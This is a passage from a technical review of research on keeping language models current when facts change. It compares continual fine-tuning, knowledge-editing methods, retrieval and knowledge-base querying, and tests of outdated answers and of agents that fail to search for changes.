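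Choi tested another remedy, O-LoRA, as did O'Neill and colleagues. It pushes each new update in directions that earlier updates have not used. In Choi's test, it retained slightly less (0.644) than ordinary LoRA trained on each month's facts in turn (0.657). O'Neill and colleagues found 46.7% with O-LoRA and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish a benefit. Replaying old facts worked far better in Choi's test, retaining 0.846 even at rank 8.

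Skipping further training worked even better on changed facts. When Choi instead stored the facts in an index and looked them up for each question, retention was 0.999. However, the index grew from 1,955 entries to 11,698, and irrelevant entries lowered accuracy on unrelated trivia questions by 5 points.

### The order of the original training

How easily a model can be updated also depends on how it first learned its facts. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on the biographies of 25,000 invented people for the years 2000 to 2024. Birthdays stayed the same, while employers changed often. Some models received each person's records in date order, and others received the same records shuffled.

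The models trained in date order mostly recalled the latest facts and lost those from earlier years, while those trained on shuffled records did reasonably well on every year. But when Zhao and Zhu trained both kinds of model on new facts, the date-ordered models needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps. In one comparison, replacing a previously learned value took 51 steps in the date-ordered models and 88 in the shuffled ones.

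They explain the difference with a formula for the number of steps:

N ≈ D₀ / (η × A × ‖g₀‖₁).

D₀ is the gap before the update, the log-probability of the old answer minus that of the new one. η is the learning rate, and A is a constant fitted once for all models. ‖g₀‖₁ is the total size of the gradient at the start, which measures how strongly the weights respond to the new fact. In the comparison above, the model trained in date order had a gap 1.27 times as large but a gradient 2.82 times as large. The formula therefore predicts that it needs about 1.27/2.82 = 45% as many steps, but it needed 58%.

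Zhao and Zhu counted an update as complete as soon as the new answer became more probable than the old one. This is a weak standard, but they report the same pattern under stricter ones. They also tested only small models, the largest with 682 million parameters.

A model that a developer updates every month is also trained on facts in date order. If the same effect holds for real text, such a model should learn each new batch quickly but do poorly on facts from earlier years, unless the developer replays the older data. A tester who scores only the latest changes would then see the fast learning but miss the poor performance on older facts.

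## Do edits to single facts work on real changes?

Knowledge editing works fairly well on a real change when it is the only edit made to the model. The older methods that rewrite a model's weights ruin the model within a few hundred edits. A newer one has made half a million edits without ruining the model, but in the largest comparison, models did best when they could look facts up. Questions that combine two changed facts remain hard for every method.

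### How the methods change an answer

In ROME, Meng and colleagues (2022) treated part of a layer's weights as a lookup table. When the model processes a subject's name, such as "Japan", the layer produces a pattern of numbers that acts as a key. Multiplying the key by a weight matrix gives a value, which helps the model recall facts about Japan. ROME computes a value that would lead the model to the new answer, then changes the matrix so that the key for Japan produces that value. MEMIT works the same way but spreads the change over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once.

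MEND starts from ordinary fine-tuning, where training on a new fact produces a gradient that gives the direction each weight should move. A small second network, trained beforehand on other edits, then turns this gradient into a change meant to affect only the chosen fact.

WISE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores all edits in a copy of one layer's matrix, called the side memory. A router uses the model's internal activity to predict whether each query concerns an edited fact. If the router predicts that it does, the model uses the side memory, and otherwise it uses the original matrix.

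Retrieval doesn't change the model at all. A search system finds the relevant fact in a store and adds it to the prompt.

### One real change at a time

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested these approaches, except WISE, on the 10,412 real replacements they had taken from WikiFactDiff. They edited GPT-J and scored each edit separately, so they did not test whether an edit still held after later ones. For retrieval, they put the correct fact before each question, so they did not test how hard it is to find.

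The two middle columns below show how much more probable the new answer is than the old one, on average, in percentage points. "Same wording" is the efficacy difference, and "other wordings" covers the four alternative templates. Fluency measures the variety of short word sequences in the model's text, so it falls when the model repeats itself.

| Method | Same wording | Other wordings | Fluency |
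|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | −1.4 | −1.3 | 5.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 45.9 | 45.7 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | 12.9 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 28.8 | 4.9 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 59.5 | 5.2 |
| MEMIT | 87.4 | 42.1 | 5.2 |
| Prompting | 58.6 | 30.8 | 4.4 |

ROME's lead was close to the maximum of 100 when the probe repeated the sentence used for the edit, but it fell by 36 points with other wordings. MEND and MEMIT lost more than half of their leads. The effect of these edits therefore depends partly on the wording used to make them. Success scores barely reflect this, because with other wordings every method except limited fine-tuning still ranked the new answer above the old one in at least 93% of cases.

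Plain fine-tuning did just as well when the wording changed, but its fluency score shows that it severely damaged the model. The model may have started repeating the new answer after almost any prompt, which would also explain why the wording made no difference.

Prompting did surprisingly badly, given that it puts the answer directly before the question. GPT-J dates from 2021 and was not trained to follow instructions, so newer models would probably use the prompt better.

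The results mostly agreed with earlier ones on CounterFact, so invented edits were a reasonable guide to how these methods handle a single replacement. But only a tenth of the updates in WikiFactDiff are replacements, and the researchers found that existing methods handled no other kind. If a fact expires, as when a footballer leaves a club without joining another, the method has no new answer to write. New entities have no old answer to replace, which may be why weight editing did so badly on ParallelEvents.

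Speed is also a problem for long sequences of edits. ROME took 4.9 seconds per edit and MEMIT took 41.4. At ROME's rate, the 506,035 edits in WikiBigEdit would take about four weeks on the same graphics card.

### Half a million edits in sequence

Thede and colleagues applied WikiBigEdit's edits one interval after another to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, without restoring the original models in between. This is closer to real use, since a developer who corrects a fact in March wants that correction to still hold after more corrections in April.

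In Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell rapidly within the first few hundred edits made with ROME, a revised version of ROME, or MEMIT, until the model collapsed. WISE avoided a collapse and took in new facts for longer, but its accuracy declined steadily and had returned to the unedited model's level by 10,000 edits.

Writing many facts into the same weights risks collapse. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *UltraEdit* that repeated changes to overlapping weights build up and interfere with earlier edits. An edit that is harmless in WikiFactDiff's test can therefore still do harm when it is the four-hundredth in a row.

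Thede and colleagues compared the editing methods with LoRA fine-tuning and with retrieval. The table shows their published results, averaged over the five models. The "in character" questions are versions written in the style of a character, such as a pirate or a detective.

| Method | Original questions | Rephrased | In character | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4% | 43.3% | 37.7% | 40.1% |
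| LoRA fine-tuning | 52.8% | 47.2% | 39.2% | 36.7% |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3% | 58.3% | 53.2% | 47.4% |
| Retrieval | 97.1% | 84.3% | 72.6% | 48.6% |

Merging means that after each interval the researchers kept only a quarter of the change in the weights:

new weights = 0.75 × weights before the interval + 0.25 × weights after training.

Keeping only a quarter of each change slows learning, so merging trailed plain fine-tuning at first. It moved ahead after about 100,000 edits, during the third of the eight intervals, and the merged model forgot very little after that. When the researchers kept half of each change instead, the model learned more at first but lost more later. A test that ended after two intervals would have favored plain fine-tuning. In Choi's comparison of replay and consolidation, the better method also depended on when the models were tested.

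The averages overstate the benefit of merging for a typical model. Plain fine-tuning cut Mistral 7B's accuracy on the original questions from 48.8% to an average of 29.2%. Without Mistral, merging's lead on these questions shrinks from about 10 points to 5.

Thede and colleagues used a LoRA rank of 4 because rank 64 caused more forgetting and made some models fail outright. In Choi's experiments, however, models retained more updates at higher ranks. The difference may come from replay. Choi trained on all earlier changes every month, so extra capacity helped the model store them, whereas Thede and colleagues trained only on the latest interval, so extra capacity let new facts overwrite more of the old ones.

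### When the store holds the test questions

Retrieval performed best by a wide margin, though it roughly doubled the time the model needs to process a query. However, the test favored retrieval. The researchers stored each update as a question with its answer, and looked up the two stored questions most similar to the one being asked. For the original questions, the store contained the exact test question with its correct answer. The score of 97.1% therefore shows mainly that the search can find an identical string and that the model can copy the answer next to it.

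The fine-tuned models trained on the same questions and answers that were in the retrieval store, so they had the same information. Retrieval had the advantage because its task was easy. In practice, the store would more likely hold news articles or encyclopedia pages, and the system would have to find the right passage and extract the fact. The low scores on LiveSearchBench's 2025 questions, even with retrieved passages, suggest how much harder this can be, though many of those questions were also more complicated.

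The rephrased questions are a better test because the search can't match identical text, though they are still only reworded versions of the stored questions. Retrieval's accuracy on them is 78.64% in the paper's main text. This is a few points below the average in the table, possibly because the main-text figure includes more questions from earlier intervals.

Retrieval also became less accurate on rephrased questions from earlier intervals as the store grew, although nothing had been deleted. With more entries, the search more often returned a similar question about something else. Looking up more entries per query helped, but the model took three times as long with 100 entries as with one.

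### Questions that need two facts

WikiBigEdit's two-step questions combine two changed facts. For example, the facts that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod could give the question "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" The model should be able to answer if an update has taught it both facts.

Retrieval found the first fact for fewer than half of these questions, the second even less often, and both for only 10%. For example, the question about podcasts doesn't mention the iPod, so a search based on similarity is unlikely to return a stored question about who manufactures it. The system also had room for only two entries, so a single wrong one ruled out finding both facts. Allowing more entries raised the two-step scores.

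Finding the facts was part of the problem, but even with both facts in the prompt, accuracy was hardly better than with only the first. Thede and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to combine retrieved facts without training for it.

The two-step scores in the table are therefore hard to interpret as evidence of reasoning. Models scored 40.1% before any update because they already knew many of the facts, and retrieval added only 8.5 points. Merged LoRA added almost as much (7.3 points) without any lookup, even though it was more than 30 points behind retrieval on the original questions. A method's success with single facts is weak evidence of whether the model can use them.

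### A method that survives half a million edits

Thede and colleagues concluded that existing editing methods were unsuitable for long sequences of edits. Gu and colleagues responded with UltraEdit, which changes the weights directly but doesn't collapse on WikiBigEdit.

UltraEdit processes edits in batches of 100. For each edit it records two things at the chosen layers: the hidden state, which is the model's internal activity at the answer, and the gradient, which shows how the layer's output should change. It then rescales both by subtracting the average over all edits so far and dividing by their standard deviation. The rescaled gradients, weighted by the size of the rescaled hidden states, give the desired changes. Finally, it calculates the change in the weights in one step:

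Δθ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹ HᵀV.

Each row of H is the hidden state for one edit, and each row of V is the corresponding desired change. The formula finds the Δθ that comes closest to producing V from H, with a penalty on large changes to the weights. The identity matrix I comes from this penalty.

The rescaling worked only when the averages were continually updated. Gu and colleagues tested this with 20,000 edits from ZsRE, an older set of simple factual questions. Accuracy was 84.5% with the full method, 36.2% without the rescaling, and 1.1% with the rescaling but without updating the averages. Their explanation is that each edit slightly shifts the model's internal activity, so measurements from the original model soon no longer match it.

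The next table shows their results for Mistral 7B on WikiBigEdit. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and MEMIT and is meant to restrict each change to directions that don't affect existing knowledge. RLEdit trains a second network, as MEND does.

| Method | Edits | Original questions | Rephrased | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 39.1% | 38.2% | 29.9% |
| WISE | 17,000 | 37.3% | 33.4% | 9.0% |
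| AlphaEdit | 17,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RLEdit | 17,000 | 57.6% | 52.5% | 22.4% |
| UltraEdit | 17,000 | 76.0% | 70.2% | 35.8% |
| UltraEdit | 500,000 | 71.8% | 65.6% | not reported |

These results support much of the earlier conclusion. WISE again scored close to the unedited model, and AlphaEdit left the model unusable. AlphaEdit did better on the two other models in this comparison, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. After editing, they answered more than 60% of the original questions correctly but almost no two-step ones.

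UltraEdit shows that methods of this kind don't have to collapse. Between 17,000 and 500,000 edits, its score fell by only about 4 points on Mistral, though by nearly 11 on Llama 3 8B. Two-step questions remained difficult, and UltraEdit raised Mistral's score on them by 6 points, compared with 37 on the original questions.

Gu and colleagues' main results don't include retrieval, so they provide no evidence against its lead. The two papers' scores also can't be compared directly. Before any update, Mistral 7B scored 48.8% in Thede and colleagues' test and 39.1% in Gu and colleagues' test, so the questions, the scoring or the model version must differ.

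UltraEdit's larger claim, that it supports 2 million edits, is based on a different dataset. Gu and colleagues made it from ordinary Wikidata facts rather than changes between snapshots, and the unedited models already answered between 22% and 31% of the questions correctly. The dataset tests how many facts a method can write into a model, but not whether the method can replace outdated ones.

### Does UltraEdit damage other facts?

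Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on unrelated ZsRE questions from 38.9% to 49.5% after 20,000 edits. But Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, tested UltraEdit on Llama 3.1 8B, also with ZsRE, and found that its score on unrelated questions fell steadily, from 0.69 after 100 edits to 0.42 after 10,000.

The two findings are compatible because the scores measure different things. Gu and colleagues score answers by whether they are correct. Fang and colleagues define locality as giving the same answer as the unedited model, so an answer that changes from wrong to right counts against the method. Editing could therefore change most of a model's answers to unrelated questions and still make more of them correct than before, perhaps because the model has learned the expected form of an answer.

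On WikiBigEdit, UltraEdit's accuracy on the locality questions also rose with the number of edits, from 46.1% to 55.4% on Mistral. Some of those questions are about facts that were also edited, so more edits teach the model more of the answers. Neither rise shows that the edits left the model's other knowledge intact.

Even so, UltraEdit's performance declined much more slowly than AlphaEdit's in Fang and colleagues' test. They scored each method by the geometric mean of its accuracy on the edited questions, its accuracy on rephrased ones, and its locality. Between 2,000 and 10,000 edits, UltraEdit's score fell from 0.73 to 0.67, while AlphaEdit's fell from 0.82 to 0.08. Fang and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's drop to its protective filter, which it calculates only once, from a sample of the original model's activity, so the filter can't protect facts added by later edits.

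*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that editing methods began to fail at different points in a sequence of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, but all the methods tested eventually declined.

### Storing edits beside the model

Fang and colleagues' own method, HoReN, leaves the model's weights frozen and stores each edit as a separate entry with a key and a value. The key is the direction of the model's internal activity for the edited question, and the value is a set of numbers that steers the model to the new answer. When a new question comes in, HoReN shifts the activity for that question slightly towards the most similar keys. If the result is close enough to one of the keys, HoReN adds that key's value to a layer's output. Otherwise, the model answers as before.

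GRACE, an older method of this type, shows why matching is the hard part. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered at least 99% of edited ZsRE questions correctly, but only about 5% of rephrased ones. It had stored the facts but rarely retrieved them when the wording changed. After 1,000 edits, HoReN scored 99% and 93% on the same two tests, and all three of its scores were still above 89% after 50,000 edits.

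WikiBigEdit was harder for HoReN, which, with up to 3,000 edits, answered about 99% of the edited questions correctly but only 75% to 77% of the rephrased ones. Its locality score was between 0.63 and 0.68, so about a third of the answers that should have stayed the same changed, even though the weights were frozen. The locality questions in WikiBigEdit resemble the edited ones in subject and relation, so HoReN probably treated many of them as edited questions. Retrieval has the same weakness because it also depends on distinguishing similar questions.

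Three thousand edits are also less than 1% of WikiBigEdit. HoReN needs about 4 million extra parameters for every 1,000 edits, so the full set would take about 2 billion, a quarter of the model's size. When a fact changes twice, HoReN adds a new entry and keeps the earlier one. Fang and colleagues leave conflicts between edits over time to future work.

### Perfect after each edit, lost after 200

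Testing each edit only when it is made can be misleading. Choi used WISE to apply 200 real changes one after another. Immediately after each edit, the model gave the new answer every time, for a score of 1.000. After the last edit, Choi tested all 200 changes with multiple-choice questions. The model scored 0.390 on a mix of six relations and 0.330 when every change was a sports player's new team. The unedited model scored about 0.40.

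The two scores aren't directly comparable, because one checks whether the model reproduces the edited answer and the other makes it choose from a list. But the edited and unedited models were compared on the same kind of test, and no benefit from the edits remained.

The model's answers explain part of the failure. After the edits about teams, it gave the same answer to 80% of the questions and only 12 different answers in total. After edits across six relations, the most common answer made up 58.5% of the total, and there were 45 different answers. The side memory seems to have merged many edits into a few answers, more so when the edits were similar.

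Choi warns against attributing the result to similarity alone, because the two sets of changes also differ in other ways, such as how hard the relations are. The result comes from only one implementation of WISE. It still matters for tests on real changes because Wikidata updates are often concentrated in a few relations, so a test with a balanced mix of relations could make an editing method look better than it would in use.

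### Letting the model query a knowledge base

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) avoids editing the model by training it to take its facts from a knowledge base as it writes. When the model is about to state Japan's population, for instance, it produces a special token for the relation "population", followed by "Japan". The system looks up the figure in the knowledge base and inserts it into the text, and the model continues from there. To update a fact, someone changes its record in the knowledge base.

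The researchers sampled facts from YAGO, a knowledge base derived mainly from Wikidata, and had GPT-5 mini write roughly 37,000 paragraphs around them, with the queries in the right places. They then trained Qwen3 models on these paragraphs with LoRA, but left the inserted objects out of the training objective so that the models would learn when to query for a fact instead of memorizing it. In a tenth of the queries, they replaced the result with a failure token, which taught the models to answer from memory when a record was missing.

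To test updates, they replaced facts about 400 subjects with those of other subjects of the same type. Paris, for example, might receive London's population, area and location. They asked 1,072 questions about the altered facts and compared KARLA with graph retrieval, which puts all of a subject's recorded facts into the prompt. Both used Qwen3 4B.

| Popularity of the subject | KARLA | Graph retrieval |
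|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 97.3% | 89.1% |
| Second quarter | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Third quarter | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| Highest quarter | 95.6% | 77.8% |
| All | 96.1% | 87.3% |

KARLA reached this score as soon as the researchers swapped the knowledge base. Models fine-tuned on the altered facts needed hundreds of training steps to reach acceptable accuracy. Graph retrieval did worst on the most popular subjects, probably because the model relied on its own strong memory of them instead of the prompt. KARLA was less prone to this problem because it inserted the answer directly into the model's output. Most of its remaining errors came from choosing the wrong relation or subject.

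These changes were invented, and giving Paris London's facts contradicts a model's memory far more than most real updates would. That makes the test hard, but it is easy in other respects because every answer was in the knowledge base and KARLA had been trained to query its relations. KARLA needs more training to use a new relation, and Crespin and colleagues leave questions that need several lookups to future work.

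The test doesn't cover outdated values, which real records would add. Wikidata keeps former values beside current ones, and KARLA picks an answer at random when a query has several. This is harmless for a singer's awards, but if the knowledge base listed both Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham as head of the British government, KARLA would be as likely to insert the outdated answer as the new one. KARLA's operators would first have to remove expired values, using the same end dates and ranks that testers need to build reliable probes.

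## Does the updated model still give the old answer?

A model can learn a new answer without losing the old one. Many models that have learned about a change still give the outdated answer unless the question includes a date. Similarly, models that can search the web easily find a change when asked about it, but often don't check for one when the request doesn't mention it.

### Dating the old fact instead of erasing it

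Suppose two updated models each name Andy Burnham as prime minister in answer to 60 of 100 differently worded questions. On the remaining 40, the first model declines to answer and the second gives the outdated answer, Keir Starmer. Both have the same accuracy on the new answer, but the second misleads its users, who get a plausible name and no sign that it is out of date. A tester can see this difference only by storing the outdated answer with each probe and counting how often the model gives it.

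The updated model should still name Starmer when asked "Who was prime minister in 2025?", just as it should name Boris Johnson for 2020. An update should in effect give the old fact an end date, as Wikidata's editors do.

Early editing methods did not preserve the old answer for questions about the past. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took 8,820 chains of successive facts from the knowledge base YAGO, such as the list of US presidents, and kept only those in which GPT-J already knew a fact. They edited the model to replace that fact with the next one in the chain, then asked about both facts, giving the dates of the old one. After an edit from Obama to Trump, for example, they asked who was president from 2009 to 2017.

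| Method | New fact | Replaced fact | Replaced fact, if both facts were edited in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.47% | 1.73% | 30.14% |
| ROME | 99.99% | 2.41% | 20.25% |
| MEMIT | 99.66% | 2.22% | 30.31% |

The edits included the date when each new fact began, yet the models gave the new answer for earlier years too or lost the old one in some other way. The last column shows results for the researchers' remedy, which writes both facts into the model with their dates and trains it to predict those dates. Even with this remedy, the models failed at least two-thirds of the questions about the past, and MEMIT's score on new facts fell to 86.40%.

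Liu and colleagues found the same failure with WISE. After they edited a model with the names of successive holders of the title of world's richest person, it gave the most recent name whatever date they asked about. *PRISM Edit* (2026) attributes the failure to methods that write a single answer for each subject and relation, and proposes edits that use the way an unedited model already responds to dates.

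Further training can also damage a model's recall of what was true in a given past year, though less severely. Zhao and Zhu trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on real facts that changed between 2001 and 2023, and mixed some of the older answers into the training data. For facts whose older answers they left out, the model lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had originally got right.

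### Scoring both answers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) introduced EvolvingQA in *Carpe Diem*. It scores the outdated answer as well as the updated one. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from February to August 2023 and had GPT-3.5 write a question with two answers wherever a fact had changed. For example, if Alaska were a country, it would be the world's 16th largest according to the February text and the 17th according to the March text.

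The model is a T5 with 737 million parameters, trained on the February Wikipedia and then on each month's changed text. The table shows how often it gave the old and new answers to the August questions, and which it chose when limited to those two.

| Method | Gives outdated answer | Gives updated answer | Prefers outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2.65% | 2.33% | 53.5% |
| Training all weights | 2.10% | 2.05% | 52.4% |
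| K-Adapter | 2.58% | 2.70% | 51.7% |
| LoRA | 2.55% | 2.54% | 52.4% |
| Retrieval | 4.28% | 21.33% | not reported |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the trained models remained outdated. The scores support a weaker claim, because the models had hardly learned the old answers either, so the updates had little old knowledge to replace. The outdated answers to the March questions come from text the original model had just been trained on, yet it gave those answers only 2.30% of the time and preferred them in 53.3% of cases, where chance is 50%.

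The researchers also found that passages with an updated fact produced much smaller gradients than passages with an entirely new one. They suggest that an updated sentence looks so much like the old one that the model treats it as familiar. If so, ordinary training changes a model less when it has to replace an old answer than when it has to add a new fact.

Adding "As of May 2023" to the questions made the scores considerably worse. When a question asked for a date, the models tended to repeat the one in the prompt. Larger models respond to dates very differently.

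### When the newer fact is in the model but loses

A model that gives an outdated answer may lack the newer fact, or it may have stored both facts and still give the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case "parametric temporal conflict", where "parametric" means that both facts are in the model's weights.

They collected 8,746 handovers from Wikidata, dated from 2010 to 2024, in five kinds of post: head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Each new holder had to follow the old one without a gap, and the old one had to have served long enough to be well covered in training text. The researchers then asked a plain question ("Who is the [role] of [subject]?") and a dated one ("As of [date], who was the [role] of [subject]?"), and compared the average log-probability per token of the two names.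 A handover counts as a conflict if it meets three conditions:

- After the plain question, the older name is more likely.
- After the dated question, the newer name is more likely.
- After the dated question, the newer name has an average log-probability of at least −3, which is roughly a 5% chance per token.

If a handover fails the last condition, the researchers treat the newer fact as unknown to that model and exclude the handover. Between 28% and 66% of the handovers remained, depending on the model. The table shows how many of these were conflicts, and how often two short additions to the plain question resolved a conflict in favor of the newer name.

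| Model | Conflicts | Resolved by a date, as in "In 2024: ..." | Resolved by asking for the most current fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

The date doesn't indicate who the new holder is, so the model must already have had some information about the handover. In these cases, the model has stored the fact but fails to recall it without a date. Teaching the fact again would supply information the model already has, and a tester who used only undated probes would wrongly conclude that training had failed to teach it.

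The 61% to 81% is less independent evidence than it seems, though. It covers only cases selected because one dated wording favored the newer name, so it measures how often a second dated wording did too.

Most preferences for the older name also did not meet the definition of a conflict. Each model scored the older name higher in 53% to 54% of all 8,746 handovers. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 4,700 handovers, of which 596 were conflicts. In the remaining seven-eighths, the test did not show that the newer fact was available to the model. Many of these cases may be gaps in knowledge, and others may reflect how common the names are, as with Conte and Draghi.

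To find where the two answers diverge, Hossain and colleagues copied the model's internal activity at the end of the dated question into its processing of the plain one. Copying at the most effective layer switched the preferred name in 72% to 85% of conflicts. The most effective layers are near the end of the model, so the copied activity may already have contained the answer to the dated question. In a stricter test, they added only the average shift in activity that a date causes. This switched the preferred name in 29% to 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% for a random shift of the same size.

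The researchers warn that their rates do not estimate how often users get outdated answers. The four models had no chat training, and they often produced definitions instead of names when they could write freely.

### Choosing the current answer but writing the old one

In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested written answers from 12 chat models, the newest being GPT-5 mini. They wrote up to 922 questions from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from the World Health Organization's outbreak reports. One question was how many of Amazon's regions offer its search service Kendra, and the answer has been 4, 5 and 7 at different times. The correct answer for each model was the latest one published before that model's stated cutoff.

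The models scored between 53% and 76% when they chose from a list, but 12% to 51% when they wrote the answer. Between 23% and 55% of the written answers were outdated. When a model wrote an outdated answer, it still picked the current one from the list 32% of the time for disease outbreaks, 41% for Microsoft's services and 45% for Amazon's, averaged over the models. Some of these choices must be lucky guesses, but the result suggests that models often have a newer fact that they don't produce when they write the answer.

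A multiple-choice question that omits the outdated answer can also make a model look more up to date than it is. GPT-4.1 mini scored 62.8% on all the multiple-choice questions about Amazon's services, but 47.8% on those with a formerly correct answer among the options.

### Vietnam's new provinces

Phan and Nguyen published the most detailed test of this problem, *ViAdminShift*, in November 2026. When Vietnam merged most of its provinces on 1 July 2025, thousands of places changed province. For example, the commune of Hòa Hiệp went from Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province to Ho Chi Minh City.

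The main experiment tested 67 models on which province an old address is in, using three versions of each question. The plain version gives no hint of time, another begins with "as of" and a date one month after the reform, and the third begins with "after the 2025 reorganization". Most models answered questions on roughly 80 addresses whose province had merged into one with a different name.

Phan and Nguyen counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of these addresses when the question mentioned the reorganization. Twenty models passed, including just one of the 26 open models they ran themselves instead of through an online service. Three other runs were invalid because the models returned empty answers, so the true number may be higher.

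With the plain question, 14 of these 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11% of the addresses. The other six scored between 24% and 55%. Muse-Glimmer-30B, which receives the current date automatically, scored highest (55%), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (52%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (51%). Adding the "as of" date raised six models to 100%, but some gained much less. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 20% with the date and 78% when the question mentioned the reorganization.

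An answer counts as correct in these scores only if it leaves out the old province, which penalizes models that explain the change. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2% on the plain question, but 86% of its answers mentioned the new province, usually after the old one. Phan and Nguyen therefore also count answers that give only the old province, which don't tell the user that anything has changed.

Naming the reorganization can also inflate a score, because it prompts the model to guess a merger. MiniMax-M3, which failed the knowledge test, went from 0% on the plain question to 43% with this hint, but stayed below 10% with the date alone. Giving only the date is therefore a better test of what a model knows, but it also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to answer that wards had changed province when they had not. Their accuracy on these control questions fell by about 20 points.

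An old address in the question may lead a model to answer from the old map. When Phan and Nguyen removed the old province from the question, 19 of the 20 models still scored at most 11%, but the question still named an abolished district. They then asked about wards by their new names, without a district. For names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province in 82% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in at least 85%. The old address therefore seems to explain the old answers from these two Claude models, but not those from DeepSeek.

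Some models also learned the reform's main change but few of its details. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer gave the correct new province for 68% to 84% of the wards, but the correct new ward for at most 4% of the renamed ones. A tester who asks only about the main change could greatly overestimate how much of an event a model has learned.

### Where the date goes

Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. Phan and Nguyen found that this helps much less than putting the date in the question. With step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses when the system prompt stated the date. Adding "as of" and the date to the question instead made these answers less common in all eight models they compared, and reduced them by 74 percentage points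 for GPT-6. With reasoning on, this wording eliminated them in seven of eight models.

A date tool helped little. The researchers made the tool available to six models with reasoning turned off, but didn't tell them to use it, and five of the models never used it.

They suggest that a date in the system prompt may only indicate the current day, while a date in the question specifies the period the answer should cover. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Their results come from one reform and mostly from single runs, and some models gave different answers on repeated runs. Neither they nor Hossain and colleagues controlled how the models had learned the new facts, so their results don't show which kind of update produces a strong preference for the old answer.

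### Old and new documents together

A prompt that contains the new fact may also contain the old one, because retrieval systems often return documents from different dates. Phan and Nguyen gave 12 models passages from before and after the reform. The seven small models that had not learned about the reform in training gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of the questions, and stating each passage's date reduced this by at most 4 percentage points. The other five, which had learned about it, gave outdated answers to at most 5%. This suggests learning about a change helps a model choose between documents, but those five models also came from other developers or were much larger.

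Giving a model documents can even make it miss questions it had answered correctly from memory. *ViAdminShift* uses questions about the present, whereas *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* uses questions about past years. Llama 3.1 70B answered 62% of the questions about past years correctly from memory. Of those it had answered correctly, it still got 83% right when given the subject's full Wikipedia page from the following year, and 76% when given the latest version, which also covers later changes. Given only the most relevant extracts from either version, it got at least 90% right.

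### Do agents check when nobody tells them to?

An AI agent with a search tool can look up any recent change, but it first has to suspect that something may have changed. *BlindToChange* tests this by making two requests about each of its recent deaths and ended terms of office. One is a direct question, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, is alive. The other is indirect, such as a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book on programming languages. An agent passes the indirect test if it doesn't recommend Hoare.

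An agent could also pass because it would not have recommended Hoare anyway. To prevent this, the researchers kept an indirect request for a model only if that model recommended the person in all three attempts without search. They then sampled up to 200 requests of each kind per model. The events happened after the models' stated cutoffs, so the agents could learn of them only by searching.

The table shows the scores when all eight models used the same search tool. "Low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the researchers allowed.

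| Model | Deaths: direct, high | Deaths: indirect, low | Deaths: indirect, high | Ended terms: indirect, low | Ended terms: indirect, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 26.5% | 60.0% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 35.5% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 74.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 31.0% | 77.5% | 48.5% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 77.5% | 84.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
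| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | no result | 78.0% | no result | 92.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 66.5% | 86.5% | 92.5% | 93.5% |

With high reasoning, every model found at least 97% of the deaths when asked directly, but seven of the eight recommended a dead person in 13.5% to 40% of the indirect requests. The models did better with officeholders whose terms had ended, probably because officeholders change so often that models are more likely to check. With the developers' own search tools, the median gap between direct and indirect scores at high reasoning was still 27.5 points for deaths and 15 for terms.

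Most failures on deaths happened because the agent never checked whether the person had died. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning level, at least 75% of these failures involved no search at all or only searches about other parts of the request, even though the instructions included the date, the model's cutoff, and a direction to search before answering anything that might be time-sensitive. Claude Opus 4.7 made no search for 68% of the requests about deaths at low reasoning and 23% at high. When it searched at least twice, it passed nearly 80% of the time at either level. More reasoning helped almost entirely by making the models search for the change.

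These failure rates apply to requests where the model's first choice was someone who had died or left office, so they would be much lower across ordinary requests. All eight developers have since released newer models, which *BlindToChange* doesn't test.

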